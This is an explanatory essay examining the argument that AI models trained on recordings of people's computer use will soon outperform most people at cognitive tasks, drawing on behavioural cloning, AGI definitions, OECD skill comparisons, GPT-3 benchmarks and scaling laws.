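# Will computers soon outperform most people at most cognitive tasks? The argument from imitating recorded computer use

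## The argument and the ideas it uses

Proponents of the argument from imitating recorded computer use hold that an artificial intelligence (AI) model trained on enough recordings of people's screens, mouse movements and keystrokes would learn to do most of the work people do on computers. Computers would then soon outperform most people at most cognitive tasks, meaning tasks that are difficult because of the thinking they require, not because they involve moving or sensing the physical world. Drafting a contract is a cognitive task, but laying bricks mostly isn't. Much of the support for this forecast comes from GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 only to continue text, but Gwern's *scaling hypothesis* lists arithmetic, translation, anagrams and analogy questions among the things it did when a user typed in some examples. If a model can learn this much by imitating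 what people write, it might learn to do most office work by imitating what they do on their computers.

Spelled out, the argument has six premises.

1. People can do most cognitive tasks through a computer, with a screen, a keyboard, a mouse and sometimes audio.
2. Imitating text gave GPT-3 broad ability, and imitating actions would give a model broad ability in the same way.
3. Someone can gather enough recordings.
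4. A model trained on those recordings would act competently, on long tasks as well as short ones.
5. Ability copied from skilled people is enough to outperform most people.
6. All this can happen soon.

Computers could soon outperform most people at most cognitive tasks even if imitating recorded computer use is not the reason. If nobody ever gathers enough recordings, for example, some other kind of training might still bring computers to that level. But other false premises would make the forecast wrong too. If most cognitive tasks turned out to require being physically present, no way of training software would make it true.

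Premise 5 also requires less than it seems to. Most people are not bookkeepers, so a faithful copy of an ordinary bookkeeper would keep books better than most people do. Outperforming bookkeepers would be much harder, and imitation is an odd way to attempt it. In their survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) write that this is a common point of confusion, and that designers do not generally intend an imitator to outperform its expert, though some methods add components for that purpose.

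### Learning by prediction

A language model such as GPT-3 reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training compares these predictions with real text and adjusts the model's internal numbers to give the token that actually came next a slightly higher probability. Training on a large part of the internet teaches the model more than spelling and grammar, because knowing facts and methods of reasoning helps it predict better. Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, told the interviewer Patel in 2025 that the model gains both knowledge and intelligence, the latter by forming small internal procedures for continuing patterns it has not met before (*Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*).

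Imitation learning applies the same idea to behaviour. In the definition that Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis give, an agent tries to acquire a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each situation, from data about how an expert behaved. The data may be demonstrations, which record both the situation and the action the expert took, or bare observations, such as a video with no log of the keys pressed. Behavioural cloning is the simplest method for demonstrations. The model predicts the demonstrator's next action from everything that came before, and training minimises a quantity called the loss:

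L(θ) = −(1/T) · Σₜ log p_θ(aₜ | hₜ)

Here aₜ is the action the demonstrator took at step t, and hₜ is the history up to that point, which consists of the earlier actions and what the screen has shown. The symbol θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, p_θ(aₜ | hₜ) is the probability the model gave to that action, and T is the number of steps. Because of the logarithm, the penalty is large when the model gave the demonstrator's action a probability near zero.

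Take one click in a spreadsheet. A bookkeeper has entered twelve monthly figures, selected the empty cell below them, and now clicks the button that adds up a column. Suppose the model, seeing the same screen and the same history, gave that click a probability of 0.6, gave 0.3 to typing an equals sign, and spread the remaining 0.1 over everything else. The loss for this step is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. After more training on similar recordings the model might give the click 0.9, and the loss would fall to about 0.11. Had the bookkeeper done something to which the model gave only 0.01, the loss would have been about 4.6. (Real systems usually split a click into several tokens, such as a pointer movement and a button press, and add up the loss over them.)

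The formula doesn't measure whether the total is correct. If the bookkeeper selected the wrong cell, the model lowers its loss by learning to select it too. The history includes the bookkeeper's reasons only if they left a trace on the screen.

If "action" is replaced with "token of text", the formula is the one developers use to train language models. The solid part of premise 2 is that a language model is a behavioural clone of people writing. Although the loss is the same for computer use, public data are much scarcer, because writers have published trillions of tokens of text while hardly anyone publishes a log of their mouse activity.

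Developers usually train models in stages. Pretraining, the first and largest stage, uses broad data and is not aimed at any particular job. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as a few thousand recordings of clerks using one payroll program. The argument has two versions, which differ in the stage that uses recordings of computer use. In the stronger version, the recordings are the pretraining data, as text was for GPT-3. In the weaker version, a model that already has general knowledge from text and images needs recordings only to learn how to turn that knowledge into clicks, which should take far fewer of them.

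In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model makes its own attempts, something scores them, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The simplest form uses the same log-probabilities as behavioural cloning, but it takes the actions from the model's own attempts and weights their log-probabilities by the reward R, so that training increases R · Σₜ log p_θ(aₜ | hₜ). In the spreadsheet example, a program would check the total and reward any sequence of actions that produced the right one, including sequences no bookkeeper ever used. A model trained this way can therefore outperform the people whose recordings it learned from, or learn without recordings, but it needs a way of scoring its attempts, and some of those attempts must succeed.

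### How the argument took shape

Efforts to build a general computer user began before GPT-3, with reinforcement learning. In December 2016 OpenAI released Universe, a software platform with more than 1,000 games, websites and other applications. OpenAI said the platform gave an AI the same interface a human has, with the program receiving screen pixels and sending keyboard and mouse events. MIT Technology Review's *New Tool Lets AI Learn to Do Almost Anything on a Computer* (2016) lists filling in forms, answering email and updating spreadsheets among the prospective uses. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, hoped that an agent would carry what it had learned in one program over to the next. Universe could also support imitation. It ran on a common remote-desktop standard, and XinReality's *OpenAI Universe* says one advantage of this was that people could give demonstrations without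 installing new software.

A subset of the browser tasks became a separate research project. In *World of Bits*, Shi, Karpathy and colleagues (2017) trained agents on web tasks with both behavioural cloning and reinforcement learning. The agents completed a range of the tasks, but the paper concluded that a large gap to human performance remained. A member of the team behind OpenAI's much later ChatGPT agent traced that product back to about 2017. Its computer-use part was codenamed "World of Bits 2", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality*.

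In the interview with Patel, Karpathy said the early work came "way too early". An agent that starts from nothing presses keys and clicks at random, and almost never earns a reward to learn from. If a form takes ten correct actions in a row and a beginner hits on the right one 1 time in 100, it will complete the form by luck once in 10²⁰ attempts. Karpathy pointed out that developers now start from a language model, which has already learned about the world before it begins using a computer. Emma Brunskill, a reinforcement-learning researcher, had raised a different worry with MIT Technology Review when Universe came out: learning by trial and error involves many mistakes, and nobody wants a million students to fail to learn fractions while a program learns to teach. Both problems are reasons to start by training an agent to imitate people who can already do the task.

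By 2019, people were discussing the imitation of recorded computer use as a safety measure. *Just Imitate Humans?*, a post on an online forum about AI risk, suggested putting a group of people in a house with a computer, showing them things, recording what they typed, and training a model to respond as the group did. Copies of the model could run faster than people and in large numbers, which might be enough to keep anyone from building something more dangerous. One commenter objected that an imitator has to spend effort on everything about its subjects, including quirks and memories irrelevant to the task, while a reinforcement learner can ignore whatever does not help it win. The commenter thought this was why reinforcement learning had reached human level in multiplayer video games before imitation had. The proposer replied that an imitator needs to model people only in the situations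 they will face. GPT-3 soon gave the proposer's side some support, because it was trained only to predict human text, quirks included, and still acquired a wide range of useful skills.

Parts of the argument appeared in several places over the next two years. In *I called it. Adept intends to make it so* (2022), a blogger recalled reacting to GPT-3 in July 2020 by remarking that the computational environment is native to computers and so is the natural place to apply machine learning. This is close to premise 1, though it doesn't involve recordings. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) provided the first finite error bounds for an imitator acting in general environments, where earlier results had described only what happens in the limit. In February 2022, DeepMind researchers observed in *A data-driven approach for learning to control computers* (2022) that large-scale expert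 demonstrations are available for computer control. They credited much of the recent success in AI to such demonstrations and to human judgements of behaviour, but their own method centred on reinforcement learning.

An essayist combined these ideas in April 2022, arguing that nobody can write good original prose on a subject without understanding it. Once a machine writes competently on many subjects, then, it would take extraordinary evidence to show that it could not learn the other human capabilities. The essayist suggested that for computer work, the only thing missing might be a vast dataset of people using their computers, which a large technology company could easily collect. Existing models would learn from it to watch the screen, move the mouse and type, and scaling them up would make most human computer work economically unnecessary.

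This argument consists almost entirely of premises 2 and 3. The essayist supported premise 4 with little more than the point that current models could grasp the basics of a user interface, which requires far less than a week's work on a company's accounts. The conclusion also differs slightly from the claim that computers will outperform most people, because it concerns the price of mental labour. That price could collapse even if the machines stayed somewhat worse than the people they replaced, as long as they were cheap.

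Adept launched the same month with a similar aim. In its founding announcement, quoted in *I called it. Adept intends to make it so*, the company set out to build "a universal collaborator for every knowledge worker", which it considered the most practical and safest path to general intelligence. In September it presented its first large model. Adept's *ACT-1* (2022) defines general intelligence as the ability to do anything a human can do in front of a computer, which builds premise 1 into the goal. The model itself was more modest, working in a web browser and choosing among the buttons and fields in a custom rendering of the page. Adept's plans centred on human feedback, and it said little about recordings at that point.

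A 2023 forum post described where the recordings would come from. Microsoft and Google were then adding AI to their office products, and companies that run on Windows, Outlook and Office, or on Chrome, already do their work inside software that could log every interaction. The writer distinguished two kinds of data. A model gets more reliable at what it already does when users pick the best of several outputs, but it can learn to do something new from a complete log of someone solving a problem. Such a log would lack only the steps in the person's head.

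The worked example was technical support. A firm records its technicians' remote-desktop sessions, along with customers' answers to whether the problem went away, trains a model to imitate the technicians, and tries it on a small fraction of customers. It then gradually replaces staff and switches from imitation to reinforcement learning. The writer expected agents for all white-collar tasks to follow. For premise 5, the writer suggested labelling each recording with the person who made it, so that the model can learn from everyone and then act like the best of them. But the writer also conceded that the approach "tops out somewhere", and that creative problem-solving is the hard part. *Preparing for AI-assisted alignment research* proposed saving safety researchers' screen recordings, keystrokes and spoken commentary so that models could later imitate how they work.

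David Luan, Adept's chief executive, stated the argument most compactly in an early 2024 interview, Latent Space's *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*. He recalled debating a professor who believed that building general intelligence would mean repeating all the computation that went into evolution. Luan answered that there is a giant shortcut, "you can behaviorally clone everything humans already know", and that language models had already used it for text. If he is right, this matters a good deal for premise 6, because it removes the main reason to expect a very long wait. He added that an agent that operates a computer the way people do can learn from records of people operating computers, while an agent that works through custom programming interfaces cannot.

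Yet Luan did not expect cloning alone to be enough. He said progress would come from combining it with the lessons of the reinforcement-learning years. World of Bits had already used both methods, and the 2023 forum writer had planned to move from one to the other. Standard Intelligence later tested imitation more purely by training a model called FDM-1 to predict the next key press or mouse movement across 11 million hours of screen video.

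## What counts as outperforming most people at most cognitive tasks

The claim that computers will soon outperform most people at most cognitive tasks could be true on some readings and false on others. "Most people" may mean more than half of all adults or more than half of those who do the task for a living, and some listeners will picture an expert. "Most tasks" may mean most kinds of task, most of the hours people spend on them, or most of the wages employers pay for them. "Outperform" may refer to the quality of the work, its speed, its cost, or how rarely it goes badly wrong.

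The date when computers count as outperforming people at a task can shift by decades depending on which people they are compared with. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent research project, traced how long programs took to progress through the range of human performance at several tasks. In limit hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes, a program called Loki played better than average in 1997, but nobody had an unbeatable program until 2015. On a standard test of labelling photographs, programs' error rate fell from the human level to about half of it between 2015 and 2017. The poker dates are rough because developers tested their programs almost entirely against professionals and other programs.

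To see how much the other choices matter, suppose an economy has only five cognitive tasks, and people spend 100 hours a week on them. Graders mark the work out of 100 without knowing who or what produced it. All the numbers are fictional.

| Task | Hours a week | Hourly wage | Median adult's score | Median practitioner's score | Computer's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating letters | 5 | $30 | 10 | 85 | 90 |
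| Summarising reports | 10 | $30 | 60 | 75 | 85 |
| Checking invoices | 15 | $20 | 65 | 90 | 80 |
| Resolving complaints | 55 | $20 | 60 | 80 | 50 |
| Planning lawsuits | 15 | $100 | 10 | 80 | 40 |

The computer outperforms the median adult at four of the five kinds of task, all except resolving complaints. The claim is therefore true if each kind counts equally. It is false if the tasks are weighted by hours, because people spend 55 of their 100 hours on complaints. It is true if they are weighted by wages, because the other four tasks account for $2,250 of the $3,350 that employers pay each week. The computer outperforms the median practitioner only at translating and summarising, so the claim is false under all three weightings.

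The result by wages depends on lawsuits, where the computer beats the median adult by 40 to 10 but no client would hire either of them. For specialised work, beating the median adult is weak evidence that a computer could replace anybody. Counting by kind has a different weakness, because there is no agreed list of kinds. *AI Evaluation* (2014) defines a cognitive ability as a property that lets an individual perform well in a range of information-processing tasks, but this doesn't settle where one task stops and the next begins. Splitting invoice checking into ten tasks would change the score.

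A computer could also outperform most people at most tasks without beating anyone at their own job. For example, five people might each work at a different task and be the best of the group at it, while a computer comes second at all five tasks. The computer would then outperform four of the five people at every task, and outperform each person at four of the five tasks.

The scores in the table are averages, so they don't show reliability. The computer's 90 for translation might come from 18 perfect letters in every 20 and two worthless ones. A translator who always scores 85 is worse on average, but a hospital would be right to prefer the translator. A company, however, may well accept the computer's 80 for checking invoices instead of the clerk's 90 if each check costs a few cents.

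Taken literally, the forecast compares computers with the median adult on the quality of their work. It often comes with economic predictions, such as the 2022 essayist's expectation that most human computer work would become unnecessary. Judging those predictions requires comparing computers with practitioners on cost and reliability as well as quality.

### Published definitions

Most published attempts to set a standard are definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI with abilities as broad as a person's. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This resembles counting by wages, but it doesn't specify which humans. It also covers physical work, so computers could outperform people at most cognitive tasks without meeting the definition. *What will remain for people to do*, a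 paper on the future of paid work, defines AGI much more strictly, requiring machines to perform all economically useful tasks more productively than people.

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates when someone could afford the computation needed to train a transformative AI, meaning one that would change the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did. One of its examples is a "virtual professional", which can do roughly what an educated person could do from a computer with an internet connection. Of all these standards, this one fits the argument from recorded computer use best, because it leaves out everything that premise 1 leaves out.

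Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind rated how well a system performs separately from how many kinds of task it can do. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises their scheme, in which a "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" system at least the 90th, and a system at the next level at least the 99th. "Skilled" adults are those who have the relevant skill, so the competent level is close to the median practitioner. A system can rank highly in a narrow field. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the scheme's examples, which put the chess computer Deep Blue at the 99th percentile and the language models of the time at the 50th for short essays and simple coding. Morris and colleagues graded autonomy on a separate scale, whereas OpenAI made it part of its definition.

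*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper divides cognition into ten abilities, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and gives each 10% of the total score. It measures them with tests adapted from those psychologists use to assess human intelligence. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 had full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories.

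GPT-5's 57% is neither the share of tasks at which it outperformed people nor the share of people it outperformed. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that this kind of definition demands parity across the whole profile. A system could score 90% and still be unable to remember anything new, in which case it would not qualify as AGI but might still outperform people at most tasks. The test also deliberately excludes specialised know-how. Hendrycks and colleagues describe their subject as human-level AI and not "economy-level AI", so a perfect score would not show that a system could keep a company's books.

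A newer proposal from Google DeepMind, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to measuring "most people" directly. Burnell and colleagues would give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They would then report the percentage of the sample that each system outperforms on each of ten mental faculties. A system above the median on all ten would match at least half the sample on each faculty, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost everyone in the sample. They measure speed separately because it depends partly on hardware and networks, and they warn that such tests cannot replace trials of a system on the actual work.

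### The OECD's comparison with adults

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, began comparing computers with ordinary adults well before ChatGPT. It already had a suitable test. Its Survey of Adult Skills measures how well people aged 16 to 65 handle written information, numbers and practical problems, and it places people and questions on the same scale. An adult at a given level has a 67% chance of answering a question of that level correctly. The OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023* gives these average shares of adults across its participating members:

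| Level | Literacy | Numeracy | Adaptive problem solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 8.9% | 8.6% | 7.7% |
| 1 | 17.1% | 16.3% | 21.5% |
| 2 | 31.4% | 30.6% | 38.5% |
| 3 | 30.9% | 30.6% | 27.3% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 12.2% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 1.1% | 1.7% | no such level |

The median adult is therefore at Level 2 in all three. People at Level 2 in literacy can find information in a longer text that contains some distractions, and can navigate a simple website. Weighing dense documents that contradict each other is a Level 3 skill. A computer could therefore read better than most people without reading as well as a lawyer. In adaptive problem solving, where the problem may change while someone works on it, Level 2 means handling several steps toward one clear target.

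How hard it is to outperform "most people" also depends on their country and schooling. In Finland 35% of adults reach Level 4 or 5 in literacy, while in Chile 53% are at Level 1 or below. Adults who stopped at upper secondary education scored 43 points higher in literacy than those who never completed it, which is almost a full 50-point level. The sample that Burnell and colleagues propose would therefore be harder to beat than the adult population as a whole.

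To compare workers with computers, the OECD asked 11 computer scientists in 2016 whether the technology of the day could answer each of the survey's questions on literacy, numeracy and computer-based problem solving. It did not run any programs itself. From the experts' answers, the OECD concluded that only 13% of workers used these skills every day at a level clearly above that of computers.

The OECD repeated the exercise for literacy and numeracy in 2021, with some numeracy ratings following in 2022, and published the results in *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* (2023). It counted a question as solvable if most of the experts with a definite opinion thought AI could answer it. The share of literacy questions rated solvable had risen from 55% to 80%, and from 20% to 70% among the hardest questions. That put AI's literacy at about Level 3, and 90% of adults were at that level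 or below.

The numeracy result is much less solid. The experts' votes implied that AI could answer about two-thirds of the questions, which was fewer than in 2016, and the OECD itself called the decline implausible. Five experts rated AI low on most questions and five rated it high, so a single vote often decided a question. Those who gave high ratings were thinking of a separate program for each type of question, while those who gave low ratings were thinking of one system that could reason about all of them. In discussion, both groups seemed to agree that narrow programs could pass the test and that AI still lacked general mathematical ability. The experts nevertheless expected AI to solve every literacy and numeracy question by 2026.

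Expert opinion became less necessary once language models could take tests themselves. The OECD's *Putting AI to the test* reports that two versions of GPT did better than the average student in reading on questions from PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds. As some of the experts had warned, though, a program may do well on a test and fail at similar tasks outside it, whereas a person who passes a reading test can usually handle other reading of the same kind.

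Literacy and numeracy are also only two skills. In 2025 the OECD introduced scales for nine human abilities, including social interaction, creativity and metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), and rated AI at the time at level 2 or 3 of 5. Judging performance on most cognitive tasks requires this broader kind of comparison, although "level 3 of 5" is harder to interpret than a share of adults.

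### Which cognitive tasks people can do through a computer

Premise 1 of the argument is that people can do most cognitive tasks through a computer. The best-known relevant estimate is from 2020, when the economists Dingel and Neiman studied how many jobs people could do from home during the pandemic. They used survey answers in O*NET, a US government-sponsored database of nearly 1,000 occupations, to rule out jobs in which, for example, most workers are outdoors every day or hardly use email. According to Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, they found that people could do 37% of US jobs entirely from home and these jobs paid about 46% of all wages.

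Epoch AI later made its own estimate by using the language model GPT-4o to label each task in the database as remote or not. The model labeled 34% of tasks as remote, but only 13% of occupations had all five of their most important tasks labeled that way, and only 18% had all of their top three. Epoch AI checked only a small random sample of the labels by hand, so the exact figures are uncertain. It thinks Dingel and Neiman's figure of 37% may be higher because of standards during the pandemic, when people accepted substitutes such as a doctor's appointment by video.

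All of these figures are below half, but they are shares of all work, including bricklaying, and premise 1 concerns only cognitive tasks. If nearly all remote tasks are cognitive, Epoch AI's 34% is more than half of cognitive tasks as long as cognitive tasks are less than 68% of all tasks. It seems likely that they are if teaching a class or examining a patient counts as partly physical, but less certain if both count as cognitive.

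Individual cases clarify the premise more than the totals do. Negotiating by video call clearly counts as a task someone can do on a computer, provided the computer user can listen and speak as well as click. When the stakes are high, though, negotiators might prefer to meet over dinner, so the premise covers the call but perhaps not everything that leads to a deal.

A nurse who decides how urgently patients need care on a telephone helpline already does the whole task through a headset and a screen. In an emergency department, the nurse also notices the patient's colour and breathing and feels for a pulse. Someone else could take the measurements and type them in, leaving only the judgement. But part of the nurse's skill is knowing what to check next, which is difficult when someone else does the checking.

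A mathematician who works out a proof on paper could have done it on a screen, so the task satisfies premise 1. But a recording of the mathematician's computer would show only the proof being typed up. This is a problem for premise 3, because people can do the task through a computer but mostly don't.

The hardest of these cases is a manager's judgement of a colleague. The manager fills in the appraisal form on a computer, but gathers the evidence for it over months of meetings, lunches and overheard phone calls. If everyone at the company works remotely, nearly all of the evidence passes through screens, but in an ordinary office much of it doesn't. Whether the task counts as computer-mediated therefore depends as much on how the company works as on the thinking involved.

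Premise 1 is therefore fairly plausible for tasks where the necessary information is already on a computer or someone can easily put it there. It is weakest for tasks where gathering the information is the part that takes skill.

### Doing a task and holding a job

Even a computer that did every task in a job description might not be able to hold the job. One reason is that people combine skills. In the OECD's survey data, about 36% of workers use literacy every day together with at least five other general skills, such as organising, cooperating or influencing people, and fewer than 1% use it with none of them. Jobs also change when some of their tasks disappear. The Economic Innovation Group's *The Last Ten Per Cent* criticises treating a job as a checklist and crossing off whatever a machine can do, because the remaining tasks may expand and new ones may appear.

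Trust may keep people in some jobs even after computers outperform them at the work. An auditor who signs a company's accounts gives a judgement and accepts blame if it is wrong. Even if a program's judgement were better, the law or the shareholders might still insist on a person who can lose a licence. Similarly, Restrepo (2025) describes an economic model where computers can do all valuable work, but some work that isn't essential to growth may still be left exclusively to people.

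In 2026 the OECD compared its nine ability scales with what occupations require. AI came closest to meeting the requirements of routine information processing and administrative work. It was furthest from meeting those of jobs that involve judging a situation in context, understanding other people, making complex decisions and taking responsibility. A better system might acquire the first three abilities. Responsibility depends partly on whom other people are willing to hold to account, so higher test scores would not be enough to transfer it to a computer.

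## What GPT-3 showed about learning by imitation

According to Premise 2, imitating actions would give a model broad ability, just as imitating text did for GPT-3. The premise could be wrong if GPT-3's ability was narrower than its reputation suggests, or if whatever produced that ability is specific to text.

OpenAI's own tests are the best evidence on how broad the ability was. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. GPT-3 is a Transformer, a type of neural network that predicts each token by weighing up the tokens before it, and it could take in 2,048 tokens at a time. Its design was almost the same as its predecessor GPT-2's, which had 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens. About 60% came from a filtered crawl of the web, 22%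 from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and the rest from books and Wikipedia. OpenAI also trained seven smaller versions on the same number of tokens to measure the effect of size alone.

GPT-3 needed surprisingly few examples to do a new task. Until then, developers usually fine-tuned a language model on thousands of examples or more for each new task. With GPT-3, a user could type in between 10 and 100 solved examples followed by an unsolved one, and the model would continue the pattern. The examples became part of the history from which it predicted the next token, and its parameters didn't change. This works because web pages are full of patterns that start partway down the page, such as a list of English words with their French equivalents, and a model that picks up the pattern predicts the rest of the list better.

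Brown and colleagues tested this with words that had stray punctuation marks or spaces between all their letters. GPT-3 recovered the original word 8% of the time from an instruction alone, 45% of the time after one example and about two-thirds of the time after 100. Hardly any web pages contain that exercise, so GPT-3 probably learned it from the examples. But Brown and colleagues thought it must have learned to translate during training, and that the translation examples only showed it which skill to use.

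### Where GPT-3 did well and badly

Arithmetic gives the clearest picture of how far the ability went. With examples in the prompt, GPT-3 answered this share of problems correctly:

| Problem | Correct |
|---|---|
| 2-digit addition | 100% |
| 2-digit subtraction | 98.9% |
| 3-digit addition | 80.2% |
| 3-digit subtraction | 94.2% |
| 4-digit addition or subtraction | 25–26% |
| 5-digit addition or subtraction | 9–10% |
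| 2-digit multiplication | 29.2% |
| Three single digits with brackets, such as 9 × (7 + 5) | 21.3% |

GPT-3 had not just memorised the answers. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for their 2,000 three-digit additions and found only 17, and the model's mistakes included failing to carry a one, as a child might. But GPT-3 had not fully learned the method either, since a child who has mastered carrying can also add five-digit numbers, only more slowly, and GPT-3 usually could not.

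GPT-3 translated much better into English, which made up 93% of its training text, than from English into other languages. On BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches a human one, it got 39.2 from French into English. The best system Brown and colleagues could find that had trained on paired translations got 35.0, though they suspected that better ones existed. From English into French, GPT-3 got 32.6 against 45.6, and from English into Romanian it got 21.0 against 38.5.

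Reading was just as uneven. GPT-3 came within about three points of people at answering questions in a conversation about a passage. On multiple-choice questions from high school English exams in China, it got 46.8%, while the best fine-tuned model got 90%. GPT-3 was worst at comparing two pieces of text. Asked whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, it scored 49.4%, no better than guessing. On a hard set of questions about whether one statement follows from another, the smaller versions did no better than chance, and the full model closed a little under half the gap between chance and the best system.

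For comparisons with people, the most useful test is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to professional law. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, report these averages:

| Who or what answered | Score |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25.0% |
| People without specialist training, hired online | 34.5% |
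| GPT-3 | 43.9% |
| Experts in each subject (estimate) | 89.8% |

In 2020, a model trained only to imitate text already outperformed ordinary people on a broad set of exam questions, but it fell far short of experts. It got 69% in US foreign policy and 26% in college chemistry, and nine of its ten worst subjects were ones that emphasise mathematics or calculation. Hendrycks and colleagues suspected that GPT-3 picked up facts more readily than procedures. It could complete a sentence listing the order of operations in arithmetic, but then completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3. This is awkward for premise 2, because using a computer is mostly procedure. It could also be an argument for recordings, which show people carrying out procedures that text often only describes.

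### The scaling laws

GPT-3 was a bet on a pattern that OpenAI had measured a few months earlier. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes and found that the loss, the average penalty for predicting the next token badly, fell along smooth curves:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076 when there is plenty of text

L(D) = (D_c / D)^0.095 when the model is large enough

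N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens, and N_c and D_c are constants fitted to the data. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. This 5% reduction is small, but it recurred with each doubling, and GPT-3 and its smaller versions continued the trend over another hundredfold increase in computation with only slight deviations.

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens of text takes roughly C = 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, about two per parameter to predict each token and four to adjust the parameters afterwards. A developer with a fixed amount of computation therefore has to choose between a larger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues advised using most of any increase in computation to enlarge the model. With ten times the computation, they recommended making the model about 5.5 times larger and using 1.8 times as much text.

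Two years later a DeepMind team overturned that advice. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded that size and text should grow in equal proportion. They thought the earlier work had gone wrong partly because it used very small models and didn't adapt the training schedule to the length of each run. Their result works out at about 20 tokens per parameter, which shows how unbalanced GPT-3 was:

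- GPT-3 used 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ operations, with only 1.7 tokens per parameter.
- If D = 20N, then C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N².
- The best size for GPT-3's budget is therefore N = √(3.15 × 10²³ / 120) ≈ 51 billion parameters, with D ≈ 1 trillion tokens.

OpenAI could have trained a better model than GPT-3 for the same money by making it less than a third of the size and using more than three times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this kind of prediction by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used as much computation as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, but it scored 67.6% on MMLU to Gopher's 60.0%.

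The revision made GPT-3's success harder to repeat with recordings because it called for more data as computation grows. A hundredfold increase in computation called for about 3.5 times as much data under the 2020 laws, but calls for ten times as much under the 2022 laws. Hoffmann and colleagues expected a similar trade-off for data other than text, though the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter may not apply to mouse movements. The best ratio varies even for text. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), which tried to replicate the result, cites evidence that it is lower when the text is of higher quality. Developers have also deliberately trained on far more data than the ratio calls for, since a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run. Meta reportedly trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, which *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) puts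 at more than ten times the Chinchilla amount.

Neither set of laws predicts skills. The versions of GPT-3 with up to 13 billion parameters scored about 25% on MMLU, the same as guessing, while the full model scored 43.9%. The 13-billion version got two-digit addition right only half the time. Yet the loss fell smoothly as the models grew. A developer with enough recordings could probably forecast how well a larger model would predict the next click, but not how large it would have to be to close a company's accounts.

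### From text to action

The best-known case for generalising from GPT-3 is *The Scaling Hypothesis*, by the writer Gwern Branwen. It holds that intelligence comes from simple learning methods applied to varied experience at a large enough scale, so that skills appear without anyone designing them in. The essay suggests how this could happen with arithmetic. Memorising sums is at first the easiest way for a network to predict them, but the internet contains far too many to memorise, and at some point the most compact way to predict them all is to add. The same pressure applies to every other regularity in the data. If the data are varied enough, the most compact solution may even be a general method for working out new tasks from examples.

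This explanation isn't specific to text, and some of Branwen's evidence came from systems that take actions. In one set of video games, agents trained on hundreds of levels learned those levels and got worse at others, while agents trained on thousands began to cope with levels they had never seen. On this view, a model that might memorise where the buttons are when trained on one payroll program would have to learn what a menu is for if it were trained on ten thousand programs.

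In August 2020, *Building AGI Using Language Models* (Gao, 2020) described a way to get from text to action without recordings of computer use. Leo Gao started from the fact that most of the loss on text comes from things like grammar and spelling. Once a model has those nearly right, it can improve only by being more consistent and capturing more facts about the world. A good enough predictor of text would therefore contain a model of the world, and a program could query it for possible actions and their likely results. The program would search the answers for a good plan, then use the language model to turn each step into code, commands or key presses. Gao called this a thought experiment because GPT-3 wasn't good enough at predicting the world, and admitted that nobody knew how low the loss would have to go.

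Branwen's argument supports the stronger version of premise 2, in which recordings are the pretraining data. Gao's supports the weaker version, in which recordings teach the model only how to operate the interface. If Gao is right, a large collection of recordings is useful but hardly essential.

### Fluency, understanding and grounding

Many researchers thought that people were reading too much into GPT-3. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, two long-standing critics of this kind of AI, objected that fluent text is not the same as understanding. In an interview, Stanford HAI's *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (2020), the computer scientist Oren Etzioni similarly argued that calculating which word is likely to come next, even over a huge amount of text, doesn't amount to reading it, and that GPT-3 could not understand one sentence as richly as a ten-year-old does. He compared the excitement to that of the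 1950s, when a program that proved theorems in logic convinced people that human-level intelligence was close. But he allowed that machines might reach intelligence by another route, as a Boeing 747 flies without being much like a bird.

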